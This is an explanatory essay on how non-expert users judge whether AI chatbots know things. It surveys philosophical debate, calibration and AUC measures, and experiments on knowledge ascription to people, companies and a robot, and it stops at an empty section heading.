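# How lay users decide whether an AI system knows something

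## What a user judges when asking whether an AI knows

Many people who use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no way to check the answers they get. They judge the answers by the wording, by what they already know about the subject and by how the chatbot did on earlier questions. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have run experiments on how people make this judgement and how often it matches the system's accuracy.

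A tenant who has moved out of a flat in Ohio asks a chatbot how long her landlord has to return her deposit. The chatbot answers thirty days and adds a paragraph about what he may deduct. She has never read the state's housing law, so an answer of forty-five days with the same paragraph would have looked just as good to her. If she wonders whether the chatbot actually knows, she could be asking any of three questions.

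Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant in Ohio that her landlord has thirty days to return her deposit. If she asks whether the chatbot knows this, she may be asking whether a chatbot can literally know a fact, as a housing lawyer can. She may only want to find out whether thirty days is right. Or she may want to find out whether the chatbot is good at tenancy law, because she has more questions. For a lawyer, the answers to these three questions usually agree, so people have little need to separate them in everyday talk. For a machine, they can easily differ. Its answer about the deposit can be right even if it gets most tenancy questions wrong, or wrong even if it gets nearly all of them right. And few people would say that a printed handbook of Ohio housing law knows the law, even if every page were correct.

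Reliability here means the share of questions of a given kind that a system answers correctly. The kind matters because the same chatbot may do very well on federal law and much worse on one state's housing rules. A tenant using it has to decide for herself which kind of question she has asked.

### The dispute over whether language models know

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, raised the best-known doubts about whether an AI literally knows things. Every chatbot is built around a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and returns a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines that Alice asks both her friend Bob and a chatbot which country lies south of Rwanda. Both answer Burundi. Alice can fairly say that both knew, but Shanahan thinks the word means something different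 in each case. Bob understands that Alice is asking and wants to tell her something, and he could consult a map or argue the point if she doubted him. The bare model has only the odds on which words follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", which is different from knowing where Burundi is. Shanahan accepts that the model contains knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

On the other side, the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul, in *From task structures to world models* (2023), grant LLMs a sort of knowledge that they call instrumental. It consists of abilities, such as handling language and completing tasks, and they suggest that it may be a new kind of knowledge. They contrast it with the "worldly" knowledge that people have. On their account, how much worldly knowledge an LLM has depends on how far its abilities draw on a world model, an internal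 representation of the things and processes that the text is about.

In *LLMs don't know anything* (2024), a reply, Goddu, Noë and Thompson deny that LLMs have even instrumental knowledge. They compare an LLM to a map, a tool that doesn't know the way home even though the people who draw and read it do. They also argue that predicting a pattern, however well, does not amount to understanding what causes it. Someone who repeatedly watches lights on a wall turn green, yellow and red can predict the next colour without knowing there is a traffic light outside the window.

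Much therefore depends on whether a system trained to predict text can come to do more than that. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the whole debate, Millière and Buckner (2026) think many sceptics commit what they call the redescription fallacy. These sceptics infer that LLMs only predict tokens (words or pieces of words) because developers train them to predict the next one. The inference ignores the later rounds of training, in which developers adjust the model for other ends, and it treats the goal that shaped a system as a full description of the finished system. This is an objection to *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025), which holds that a larger model is still a pattern-completer with better estimates. It is a weaker objection to Shanahan, whose argument rests mainly on what a system can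 do to check its own words. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that his claim was about when the word "belief" is appropriate, and that less caution is needed as a system gains the means to retrieve web pages, run code or steer a robot. Many chatbots in 2026 can do the first two, so his doubt about the bare model applies less to the product the tenant is using.

Recent evidence on the models themselves is mixed. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found that a single inferred degree of belief could predict much of what the most capable models answered and decided across differently worded prompts. However, *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) found that some lines of conversation led models to abandon plain facts.

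Whether an AI counts as knowing something depends on the definition of knowledge, which is a problem for anyone studying how users judge it. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) sets out five definitions from philosophy and tries some of them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model of that year. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses lay eggs. It did not know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge is a true belief that fits with everything else one believes. But it did know this under the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, because it gave sound reasoning for the answer when asked. Fierro and colleagues also surveyed about a hundred researchers on whether LLMs knew anything at the time. Of the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes; of the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. Those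 answers might be different now, but better models would not settle which definition is right.

An experimenter who wanted to mark users right or wrong on "does it know?" would first have to choose a definition of knowing, and the marks would depend on that choice. The deposit question, by contrast, has an answer in the statute. *The Polite Liar* (2025) points out that we can also judge whether an answer is justified without settling what goes on inside the machine. If a system with no access to tracking data outputs "Your package arrives Tuesday", the claim is unjustified whether or not the system has beliefs.

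Most experiments ask people to judge an AI system's answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, define human confidence as a person's estimate of the probability that an LLM's answer is correct, based only on the answer's language. Their participants tended to overestimate this probability. Other experiments ask people to predict how a system will do on further questions, which is closer to judging its reliability. A smaller group of experiments asks whether a machine "knows" something. These measure knowledge ascription, which is whether people say or judge that someone or something knows a given fact. They provide evidence about people and how they use the word, but they do not resolve the philosophers' dispute.

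### Calibration and discrimination in ten answers

Researchers can compare people's numerical confidence ratings with the correct answers, and the ratings can be wrong in two different ways.

Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions about tenancy law and gets seven right. User A finds all ten answers equally convincing and gives each a 90% chance of being correct. Calibration is the match between a person's confidence in a set of answers and the share that are right. A's confidence is 90% and the chatbot's accuracy is 70%, so A is overconfident by 20 points. A also can't tell which three answers are wrong.

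User B has the same ten answers but somehow senses which are weak. B is 90% confident in each of the seven right answers and 40% confident in each of the three wrong ones. That averages 75%, only 5 points above the actual accuracy of 70%. B's distinguishing skill is discrimination, the ability to give correct answers more confidence than wrong ones.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve, or AUC. Pick one of the right answers at random and one of the wrong answers at random. The AUC is the chance that the right one got more confidence, with a tie counting as half. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 such pairs. For A every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 10.5 out of 21, or 0.5, which is what a coin toss would achieve. B puts the right answer higher in all 21 pairs and has an AUC of 1. (The curve in the name shows the share of right answers a person accepts against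 the share of wrong ones, as the confidence they require goes from high to low. The area beneath it equals the chance just described.)

Real users are likely to fall somewhere in between. User C hands out the same numbers as B, seven 90s and three 40s, but gives one wrong answer 90% and one right answer 40%. C rates the right answer higher than the wrong one in 12 of the 21 pairs, the same in 8 and lower in 1. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 16 out of 21, or about 0.76. C's average is still 75%, so averages alone would not distinguish B from C.

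| User | Confidence in the 7 right answers | Confidence in the 3 wrong answers | Average | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% each | 90% each | 90% | 0.5 |
| A, after a general warning | 70% each | 70% each | 70% | 0.5 |
| B | 90% each | 40% each | 75% | 1 |
| C | six at 90%, one at 40% | one at 90%, two at 40% | 75% | 0.76 |

The second row shows the effect a general warning can have. Suppose the company prints a line under the chat window saying that the chatbot makes mistakes, and A lowers their confidence in every answer to 70%. A's average confidence now matches the chatbot's score exactly. The AUC is still 0.5, because the warning applied equally to all ten answers and didn't help A find the three bad ones.

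A can even score better than B on a stricter calibration check, which compares confidence with accuracy separately at each level of confidence a person used. The warned A gave every answer 70% confidence and seven in ten were right, so A is perfectly calibrated despite being unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. B can tell them apart every time but fails the check at both levels, since all of the 90% answers were right and none of the 40% answers were.

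### Acting on an answer

Whether the tenant acts on the answer is a separate matter. Reliance means acting on a system's answer. It is appropriate when the answer is right and overreliance when the answer is wrong. People can also err by ignoring a right answer.

If each user acts on an answer whenever their confidence in it is at least 60%, user A acts on all ten answers both before and after the warning, and so overrelies on the chatbot in three cases. If the threshold is 80%, A still acts on all ten before the warning but on none after it, which avoids the three wrong answers but loses the seven right ones. B acts on exactly the seven right answers at either threshold. A's more accurate average confidence after the warning changed how much A relied on the chatbot at the 80% threshold, but it did not make A more selective at either threshold.

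The average still matters. Someone who gave every right answer a 55% chance of being correct and every wrong one a 5% chance would have an AUC of 1, but with the bar at 60% would never act on any of them. The tenant also has no answer to judge before she asks her next question. To decide whether to put tenancy questions to the chatbot at all or pay a lawyer instead, she needs to know how reliable it is, and guessing 90% when the truth is 70% could cost her money.

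A person's confidence in an answer can also differ from their willingness to act on it. A tenant who thinks the chatbot's answer of thirty days is 60% likely to be right may well write to her landlord on the thirty-first day, because she would lose almost nothing by sending a letter. She would want to be much surer before filing a lawsuit that day. Researchers can therefore reach different conclusions about the same chatbot depending on whether they measure how sure people are or what they do.

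## What people count as knowing

The traditional philosophical account defines knowledge as justified true belief, one of the definitions that Fierro and colleagues tried on a language model. Suppose a tenant says her lawyer knows that the deadline for returning a deposit is thirty days. On this account, she is right if the deadline really is thirty days, the lawyer believes that it is, and the lawyer has a good reason to believe it, such as having read the statute. Someone who correctly guesses that a die has landed on three doesn't know it, because they have no good reason to believe it. A doctor who has seen strong evidence that a drug works doesn't know that it works if the drug is in fact useless, or if the doctor still doesn't believe that it works.

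To test whether ordinary people use the word this way, experimenters ask them to read and judge short invented stories called vignettes. The results conflict more than one might expect for such a common word.

### Steve and the Galactic Pulse

In *Justified True Belief revisited*, Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues asked 1,295 American adults to judge stories about a man named Steve. Quotas matched the sample to the US population in age, gender and political affiliation. Half of the stories were about whether Steve knows that the Galactic Pulse, a made-up astrophysical phenomenon, exists. The other half were about whether he knows that nitrous oxide emissions speed up climate change, a topic that divides Americans politically.

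The researchers varied four things about each story:

- **Justification.** Steve had read several high-quality studies or a few preliminary ones. Or he had heard the claim from friends in his own political party, or from acquaintances in the opposing one, and in each case either most of them accepted it or only a few did. That makes six kinds of grounds.
- **Truth.** Participants read that the claim was true, or that it was false.
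- **Belief.** Steve was confident of the claim or uncertain about it.
- **Open-mindedness.** Steve was willing to revise his beliefs or tended to stick with them.

Combining these in every possible way gives 48 stories on each topic. Each participant read 16 of the 96, drawn at random, and said whether Steve knew, yes or no. (They also rated how far he knew on a five-point scale.)

Survey researchers call this a conjoint experiment. Its main result is the average marginal component effect of each factor. For example, the 48 astrophysics stories form 24 pairs that differ only in whether Steve is confident or uncertain. The difference within a pair is the share of people who say the uncertain Steve knows minus the share who say the confident Steve knows. The effect of weak belief is the average of the 24 differences. In practice, each person reads only a random selection of the stories, so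 researchers estimate the average from those responses.

Making Steve uncertain lowered the share of people who said he knew by 42 percentage points. Making the claim true instead of false raised it by 18 points. Open-mindedness made a difference of less than one point.

Justification mattered little. The abstract puts its effect at between 0 and 5 points, though the detailed results are somewhat larger. In the astrophysics stories, replacing the high-quality studies with any of the weaker grounds lowered Steve's score by 7 to 9 points, and three of the five drops were statistically significant. In the climate stories, the drops were 4 to 6 points, and none were significant. But liberal participants marked Steve down by as much as 17 points on climate when he got the claim from political acquaintances instead of studies.

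When Steve was confident of a false claim, between 47% and 50% of participants said that he knew it, although the abstract gives the figure as "more than half". When the claim was true but Steve was uncertain, 31% said that he knew it if he had read the high-quality studies, and 21% to 25% said so if he had heard it from other people. When the Galactic Pulse did exist and Steve was confident but had read only a few preliminary studies, 74% said that he knew.

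Fischer and colleagues conclude that people ascribe knowledge on the basis of strong belief, whether or not the belief is true. However, some of their evidence is also what the traditional account predicts. That account requires belief, so participants who denied that Steve knew something when he was uncertain of it were following it. The results depart from the account in two ways. Half of the participants attributed knowledge of something false, and giving Steve better evidence made participants only slightly more willing to say that he knew.

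The comparison between belief and justification also depends on which versions of each the researchers chose. "Confident" and "uncertain" are close to opposites, but Steve's justification varied less, since even at worst he had a preliminary study or a few people's word to go on. Justification might have seemed more important if Steve had simply guessed in some of the stories.

Doubt does not always stop people from saying that someone knows something. In *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) used five stories about people who seem to know something without quite believing it, such as an exam candidate who has learned the answer but has no confidence in it. Most respondents said the characters knew it, but only a minority said the characters believed it.

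### The stolen watch

Older experiments had found that people are much stricter about truth. In *The folk conception of knowledge*, Starmans and Friedman (2012) told 144 Americans about Peter, who leaves his watch on the coffee table and goes to take a shower. A burglar breaks in silently, replaces the watch with an identical one and leaves. They asked whether Peter, still in the shower, knows that there is a watch on the table.

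He believes that there is, he has a good reason (he put one there), and there is one. So he has a justified true belief. But most philosophers would deny that he knows, because he is right only by luck. Edmund Gettier made examples like this famous in a 1963 paper, and philosophers call them Gettier cases. They are the main reason few philosophers now think justified true belief is enough for knowledge.

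Most participants disagreed with the philosophers. Given the choice between "really knows" and "only thinks", 72% said that Peter really knows there is a watch on the table. When the question was about the book, which the burglar hadn't touched, 88% chose "really knows". When the burglar left a dollar bill in place of the watch, so that Peter's belief was false, 11% chose it.

One could object that the burglar in this story causes both the bad luck and the good, so Starmans and Friedman ran a version with two burglars. One steals Katie's pen, and the other absent-mindedly leaves his own identical pen behind. In this version, 69% of participants said Katie knew there was a pen on the table, compared with 14% when the second burglar left a bandana instead.

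They also varied how good the character's reasons were. Jane, who owns a bookshop, puts a $20 bill in the cash register and goes to make coffee, and while she is away an employee swaps the bill for a newer one. If Jane had locked the register and been gone a few minutes, 70% of participants said she knew there was a $20 bill in it. If she had left it wide open for half an hour, 25% said so.

In a final experiment, Corey reads the date on a coin as 1936 and so puts it in his piggy bank. His roommate later shakes that coin out, but by chance the bank already held another coin from 1936. When Corey's coin really was from 1936, 67% of participants said he knew there was a 1936 coin in the bank. When it was a worn 1938 coin that looked like one from 1936, 30% did. On this evidence, people require a belief to be true and to rest on a good reason that is what it seems, but most still ascribe knowledge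 when a lucky swap later keeps the belief true.

### Why the results conflict

Both teams asked about people who sincerely believe something false. About one participant in nine said that Peter knew, and about half said that Steve did.

The answer options may explain part of the gap. Someone who thinks that Steve is convinced but wrong can say exactly that by choosing "only thinks", but not by answering yes or no. Gonnerman, Poag and colleagues measured the effect of the answer options in *In Our Shoes or the Protagonist's?* In their first experiment, a ten-year-old named Brian dreams that the Pythagorean theorem is true, believes it because of the dream, and hears it from his teacher a few days later. Of the participants asked to agree or disagree that Brian "already knew" the theorem, 74.7% agreed. Others had to choose between Brian thinking he already knew and Brian really knowing, and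 only 40.4% of them chose really knowing.

A related explanation is that people sometimes use "knows" to describe how things seem to the person in the story. Philosophers call this protagonist projection. In an earlier experiment that Gonnerman and colleagues describe, participants read that everyone knew stress caused ulcers until two doctors proved that bacteria did. When asked what "everyone knew" meant, 91% chose "everyone thought they knew". If Fischer's participants read the question about Steve the same way, "yes" meant only that Steve would say he knows. This would also explain why his confidence mattered so much and his evidence so little, because an uncertain Steve wouldn't say he knows.

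Starmans and Friedman considered whether their own participants had taken "really knows" to mean "is very sure", and gave a good argument against it. Peter is just as sure that his watch is there when a dollar bill is lying in its place, yet hardly anyone said that he knew. The same argument doesn't work for Steve, since about half did say that he knew.

But projection doesn't easily explain another result, from Gonnerman and colleagues. They wrote a story about Ryan, a delusional student who believes whatever the demons in his head tell him, including the name of Canada's finance minister, and asked participants to agree or disagree that Ryan knows who the minister is. 72.2% agreed when the demons had the name right, and 20.5% agreed when they had it wrong. If participants were describing the world as Ryan sees it, they should have agreed about equally often in both cases. The sample was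 small (75 people), but the result also suggests that a plain question isn't enough by itself to lead half of a group to ascribe knowledge of a falsehood.

| Experiment | The false belief | Answers on offer | Said the character knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | Steve is confident of a false scientific claim | yes / no | 47–50% |
| Gonnerman and colleagues | Ryan has the wrong finance minister | agree / disagree | 20.5% |
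| Starmans and Friedman | Katie's pen is now a bandana | really knows / only thinks | 14% |
| Starmans and Friedman | Peter's watch is now a dollar bill | really knows / only thinks | 11% |

The remaining possible explanation is a difference between the stories themselves. A reader of the watch story sees the burglar take the watch, then answers several questions about what is on the table and how it got there before judging what Peter knows. In Steve's case, the falsehood was one sentence among four, in one of sixteen very similar stories. It could also contradict the rest of the story. Some participants read that high-quality studies had demonstrated the existence of the Galactic Pulse and also that it does not exist, and a sensible person might trust the studies. In the climate stories, the "false" version contradicts real science, since nitrous oxide is a greenhouse gas. But prior opinions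 about the climate can't be the whole explanation, because truth made the same 18-point difference in astrophysics. Careless reading can't be the whole explanation either, because the sentence about Steve's confidence was just as short and easy to miss, and it had more than twice the effect.

Some researchers would say that the people who credited Steve with knowledge cannot have meant what they seemed to say. *Actual Knowledge*, a reply to critics of a theory about how people understand other minds, holds that to see someone as knowing a thing is to see their mind as connected to the world as it actually is. If so, nobody could think Steve knows about a pulse while also thinking there isn't one. One piece of evidence for the theory is that adults judge whether someone knows a fact faster than they judge whether someone believes it, which would be odd if knowledge were belief with extra conditions.

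The figure for Steve probably overstates how many people think a falsehood can literally be known. In three other tests, the share was between 11% and 21%. Running Steve's stories again with "really knows" and "only thinks" as the answers would check this directly.

### Whether people require a good reason

The evidence on whether people think knowledge requires justification is harder to interpret. Sackris and Beebe (2014) found that over half of participants attributed knowledge to people whose true beliefs came from dreams or delusions. Sackris and Beebe also used stories in which a character believes something against the evidence and turns out to be right. Gonnerman and colleagues reused two of these, about a man who is sure his wife will survive cancer despite what her doctors say and a father who is sure his daughter is innocent of murder. Across the two stories, 73.3% of participants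 agreed that the man "knew all along". When participants had to choose between saying that he really knew and that he only thought he knew, the share who said he knew fell to 28.6%.

This is close to the 25% who said that Jane really knew about the money in her open cash register. So people may require good reasons for knowledge after all, and a plain question may fail to reveal this.

Gonnerman's last experiment is evidence against the idea that the stricter wording works by exposing bad reasons. Its 288 participants read about a student who learns a true fact either from an esteemed professor or from a demon in his head. With the plain question, participants gave the two students about equal credit for knowing the fact. With the stricter choice, they gave both students less credit, and the drop was larger for the student with the professor. If the stricter wording exposed bad reasons, the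 drop should have been larger for the student with the demon. Perhaps the word "really" just makes people more demanding about everything.

Gonnerman and colleagues call it "a decent bet" that the ordinary concept of knowledge doesn't require justification, but they advise against putting much confidence in it. Participants may have thought the student's belief had some justification. A deluded man who comes up with the right name for the Secretary of State, out of billions of possible names, has probably seen it in the news.

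### When more is at stake

The tenant would want to be surer of the deadline before suing than before sending a letter. Philosophers disagree about whether she also needs better evidence to *know* the deadline when she is about to sue. Some hold that evidence that is good enough for knowledge when little is at stake can fall short when a lot is. Others think the stakes affect what she should do but not what she knows.

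Experimenters have used two main methods to test whether ordinary people's judgments about knowledge depend on what is at stake. *Stakes, Scales, and Skepticism* (Francis, Beaman and Hansen, 2019) compares them directly. In one of its stories, a medical researcher named Elaine is following a checklist to make a vaccine. In the mildest version, a mistake would give one volunteer something like a cold, and in the worst it would kill a hundred people after days of pain. With the first method, experimenters keep Elaine's evidence the same in every version and ask participants how far they agree that she knows she is making the vaccine correctly. With the second, they ask how much checking she would have to do before she knew.

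Francis and colleagues found no sign in any of their six stories that higher stakes made people less willing to ascribe knowledge when asked the first kind of question. But when asked the second kind, people demanded more checking as the stakes rose in several of the stories.

In *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, Porter, Barr and colleagues (2025) found the same split when they put both kinds of question to 17 populations in 11 countries, speaking 14 languages and including indigenous groups. Higher stakes made no detectable difference when the character's evidence was fixed, but they did when participants had to say how much evidence the character needed. Porter and colleagues conclude that people's beliefs about when one should ascribe knowledge don't match how they ascribe it.

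A participant who is asked how often Elaine must check her list "before she knows" may instead be saying how careful she ought to be with a hundred lives at risk. Several philosophers have made objections of this kind, and the participants' answers alone can't rule them out.

A third method, asking whether people take back a claim to know, gives a different result. Shurakov (2025), in *The Stakes Effect*, repeated and extended an experiment by Dinges and Zakkou in which participants imagine driving past a bank on a Friday. They remember having been there on a Saturday three weeks earlier, and tell a colleague that they know the bank will be open tomorrow. They then get a phone call. When the call was about making dinner, 7% took back the claim to know. When they learned that missing the Saturday deposit would be a disaster, 53% did, although they had heard nothing new about the bank's hours.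 When they heard about a sign saying that another branch no longer opened on Saturdays, 95% did.

Some participants might never have accepted the claim that the story had them make, so in a second experiment Shurakov first asked whether they would say "I know" and continued only with those who would. Of these, 43% still took the claim back after the disaster, compared with 6% after the harmless call. It is unclear what they were taking back, however, because a person who won't stand by "I know" when the household's money depends on it may only be refusing to vouch for the bank.

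If people treat chatbots as they treat Elaine, a tenant could be just as ready to say that the chatbot knows the deadline when she is about to sue as when she is about to send a letter. She might still look up the statute before suing, and a researcher who asked her only whether the chatbot knows the deadline would miss most of that caution.

### From a confident person to a confident machine

None of these experiments involved a machine, so applying them to chatbots is an inference. Fischer's participants read both whether Steve was confident and whether he was right. The tenant has only the chatbot's answer, but she can easily tell firm wording from hesitant wording. If she treats firm wording the way participants treated Steve's confidence, she will tend to say that the chatbot knows whenever its answer sounds sure, even when the answer is wrong. She will also be reluctant to say it knows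 when a correct answer opens with "I am not sure". Wording would be a good guide only if the chatbot's firm answers were right more often than its hesitant ones.

She may not treat it that way. The story gave Steve's confidence as a fact about his state of mind, but someone who thinks machines have no beliefs could dismiss a chatbot's firm tone as a writing style. Much depends on whether people apply the word "knows" to machines as they do to one another.

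People can also say that someone knows something without accepting it themselves. Fischer and colleagues suggest that their results help to explain why false claims about vaccines and the climate spread. But the participants who said that Steve knew about a nonexistent pulse had just read that it did not exist, and the experiment does not show that his confidence changed their minds. To find out whether a firm tone leads people to accept a chatbot's wrong answers, experimenters have to test people who don't already know the correct answers.

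## An employee, a company and a robot

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 people in the United States about a potato farm whose new fertilizer polluted the local groundwater, and asked whether Jarvis, who managed the fields, knew that it would. Some participants read that Jarvis was an employee, some a company and some a robot. The experiment was mainly about blame, but it also compares how people use the word "knew" for a person, a firm and a machine.

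### Jarvis and the fertilizer

All the participants read that Jarvis chose the fertilizer to increase the yield, and that it pollutes the groundwater in the area. The researchers varied three things:

- **Agent.** Jarvis was an employee of the farming company, a subcontracting firm (Jarvis Ltd.) or a robot with artificial intelligence that could make its own decisions.
- **Knowledge.** The next sentence was either "Jarvis knows this" or "Jarvis does not know this".
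- **Outcome.** In a dry season, the fertilizer polluted the water severely and many people fell seriously ill. In a rainy season, the rain diluted it and nobody fell ill.

That makes twelve versions. Each participant read one, so about 43 people read each version. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and how far they agreed that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater and that he wanted to. The next screen showed the story again with four statements to rate:

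- Jarvis knew he'd pollute the groundwater.
- Jarvis "knew" he'd pollute the groundwater.
- Jarvis had information that he'd pollute the groundwater.
- Jarvis was aware that he'd pollute the groundwater.

These details and the figures below come from the published version. An earlier preprint words the four statements slightly differently and lists an extra question about whether Jarvis polluted the water intentionally. Both versions report 513 participants and the same statistics for knowledge.

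In the preprint, Stuart and Kneer predicted that participants would be most hesitant to ascribe knowledge to the robot. They also expected participants to use weaker wordings for it, such as "had information". People often talk about machines in ways they don't mean literally. For example, saying that a self-driving car "wants" to change lanes is easier than describing the software that operates its indicator. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "intentional stance" means predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. A person can take this stance towards a car without thinking that the car wants anything.

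Neither prediction held. Participants tended to agree that Jarvis knew if they had read that he did, and to disagree if they had read that he didn't, whichever kind of agent he was. The sentence saying whether he knew accounted for 57% of the variation in the knowledge ratings, leaving aside the variation due to the other factors. The kind of agent accounted for about 1%, which was not statistically significant. The four wordings made only a small difference, which was no larger for the robot than for the employee or the firm. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people really do ascribe knowledge to the robot rather than just speaking loosely.

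Stuart and Kneer report one exception, among participants who had read that Jarvis knew. Those who also read that people fell ill rated the robot's knowledge lower than the employee's (p = 0.027), but there was no such gap when nobody fell ill (p = 0.910). Participants also blamed the robot less than the employee or the firm when people fell ill. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when harm occurs, people want a human who can answer for it, so they play down what the robot knew.

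The evidence that harm lowers the robot's knowledge ratings is weak. A p-value of 0.027 means that a gap at least this large would occur 27 times in 1,000 if there were no real difference. But the researchers compared the robot with the employee for both outcomes, and a common correction for two comparisons requires a p-value below 0.025. They also tested directly whether the outcome affected knowledge ratings differently for the three agents, and the result was not significant (p = 0.102). The same test for blame gave a p-value below 0.001, so the exception is much better supported for blame.

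### What participants were agreeing to

Half of the participants read "Jarvis knows this" just before rating whether Jarvis knew. Someone who thinks that no robot can know anything might still agree that Jarvis knew, because the question is about the story, which states that he did. Stuart and Kneer treat the large effect of that sentence as a check that participants had taken it in.

Participants' acceptance of the sentence is still informative, because they might well have objected to reading that the fertilizer knew. But we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have ascribed knowledge to the robot if they hadn't been told that it knew. Starmans and Friedman never told their participants that Peter knew about his watch, and let them judge for themselves. Participants could read a similar story in which the robot scans the fertilizer's safety sheet, and then be asked whether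 it knew about the pollution.

The four statements were meant to show whether participants would choose a weaker description of the robot, but they may not have tested this well. All the participants had already rated "Jarvis knew" on the previous screen, and some may have wanted to be consistent. Many participants may also have ignored the quotation marks or taken them as emphasis, in which case the statement with quotation marks gave them no weaker option. If participants had taken the marks to mean "not really", those who had read that the employee knew should have agreed much less with that version, but the wording made little difference for any of the agents. Across all participants, the correlation between ratings of the versions with and without quotation marks was 0.97, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together. Part of this correlation comes from the design,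 because people who had read that Jarvis did not know had reason to reject both statements.

Participants also rated the wordings separately instead of choosing between them. In Gonnerman and colleagues' experiments, people were less willing to ascribe knowledge when they had to choose, so asking participants to choose between "the robot knew" and "the robot only had information" would be a harder test of Stuart and Kneer's conclusion.

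In their preprint, Stuart and Kneer worry that participants imagined a futuristic, humanlike robot. The materials may have encouraged this. The robot shared the name Jarvis with the AI butler in the Iron Man films, and the statements participants rated called it "he". The appendix of the published version describes it as a robot "who can take his own decisions". Stuart and Kneer suggest repeating the experiment with a plain AI in a box and telling participants what it can do.

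People's answers also depend on how researchers ask about a machine's mind. In an earlier experiment by Jaime Banks, which Stuart and Kneer review, participants ascribed mental states equally to robots and humans who behaved the same way. But when Banks asked directly whether a particular robot had a mind, about 60% said no. Perhaps they were speaking loosely when they ascribed mental states, or perhaps they think something can have beliefs or knowledge without having a mind. We can't tell which is true of a participant who agrees that "Jarvis knew".

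Even if every participant meant the word literally, they credited the robot with knowing only one fact. Nobody asked them how often it would be right about other fertilizers, or whether they would let it choose next year's fertilizer.

### What a company knows

In the Jarvis story, participants gave the firm and the employee similar knowledge ratings. People often say that companies know things, for example that a carmaker knew its brakes were faulty. But their willingness to say so depends partly on whether the fact is bad.

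In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful. Michael and Szigeti (2019), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, found the same when a company board made the decision. They randomly split 65 participants into two groups. One group read about a board that hears a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The board replies that it doesn't care about the environment and goes ahead. 97% of this group said that the board harmed the environment intentionally. The other group read that the programme would help the environment, and only 21% of them said that the board helped it intentionally.

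A later team repeated and extended these experiments, and also asked about knowledge. In one story, a corporation launches a programme after seeing data that suggest the programme will harm the environment. In another version, the data suggest it will help. On a scale from 0 to 8, agreement that the corporation knew about the effect averaged 6.81 for harm and 5.96 for help, although the evidence was otherwise described in the same way. People judge individuals similarly. Zaręba, Paprzycka-Hausman and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Side-Effect Effect*, pooled the research on this difference between harm and help and concluded that it is robust but varies greatly in size.

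This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the Jarvis experiment, where participants seemed to ascribe less knowledge to the robot when people fell ill, because the two experiments varied different things. The corporation's side effect was either good or bad, whereas Jarvis's fertilizer always polluted and only the weather determined whether anyone suffered.

When people say that a company knows something, they may just mean that the people in charge know it. Michael and Szigeti tested a similar possibility for intentions by telling participants that every member of a board had personally opposed a programme and tried to stop it. Of those who read about a harmful programme, 76% still said the board harmed the environment intentionally. The researchers concluded that people treat a group as an agent in its own right.

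The later team's results suggest that only some people judge a board separately from the people on it. The team had 650 participants rate a board and its three members, and more than half gave the board and the members the same rating for knowledge. Participants also rated the board lower on intention when its members personally opposed the programme (4.52 on average) than when they supported it (5.76). The members' private views should not have affected the ratings of anyone who was judging the board separately.

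However, this experiment could not show whether people think a group can know something that none of its members know. In the story, the research department had told the board what the programme would do, so the members presumably knew as much as the board did.

### Whether a group can know what no member knows

Philosophers disagree about whether a group can know something that none of its members knows. Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, argue that it can. One of their examples is the USS Palau, a US Navy ship. Each member of the team tracking its position has one piece of the information, and no single sailor knows where the ship is. The crew still navigates successfully with the help of its instruments, so it seems natural to say that the crew knows where the ship is.

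Hiller and Randall defend a view close to that of the philosopher Alexander Bird. Bird thinks a group can have knowledge if it regularly produces statements, has procedures that make those statements more likely to be true, and uses the statements in its actions or further inquiries. Scientists, for example, publish papers, review one another's work, and base new research and policy on the results. On Bird's view, the scientific community could know a published finding that no living scientist remembers.

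Another philosopher, Jennifer Lackey, objects with a story about a United Nations commission on population. Its 47 members separately enter data into a computer, which calculates that the birth rate among Latinos in the United States is rising and automatically sends this result to the *New York Times*. No one is aware of the result yet, including the members. Lackey thinks if someone knows something, it must be rational for them to act on it. But if the commission voted on more funding for programmes for Latinos, the members would vote no, because they have seen no evidence of a rise. Lackey also doubts that the commission acts when the computer sends the result, any more than an elevator acts when its door opens. Lackey thinks at least some of the members responsible for a group's beliefs must have a justified belief themselves.

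Hiller and Randall reply that a members' vote is the wrong test, because a person caught off guard by a question can also fail to use what they know. They suggest that the commission could decide in advance to vote for the funding automatically if the data showed a rise. It would then act on the result even though none of its members had seen it.

Lackey could answer that the automatic vote is no different from the elevator door. The two sides would still disagree about whether knowledge requires someone to grasp the information, or only a system that turns accurate information into suitable action. Yildirim and Paul have a similar disagreement with their critics about whether a language model's abilities amount to a kind of knowledge.

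The answer affects whether we should say that an organization knows what its software has worked out. Suppose a housing agency's system works out overnight that a landlord has missed the deadline for returning a deposit. Hiller and Randall could say that the agency already knows this before staff arrive in the morning, if it has set up the system to act on such results. Lackey would say that the agency doesn't know yet.

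### Chatbots as companions

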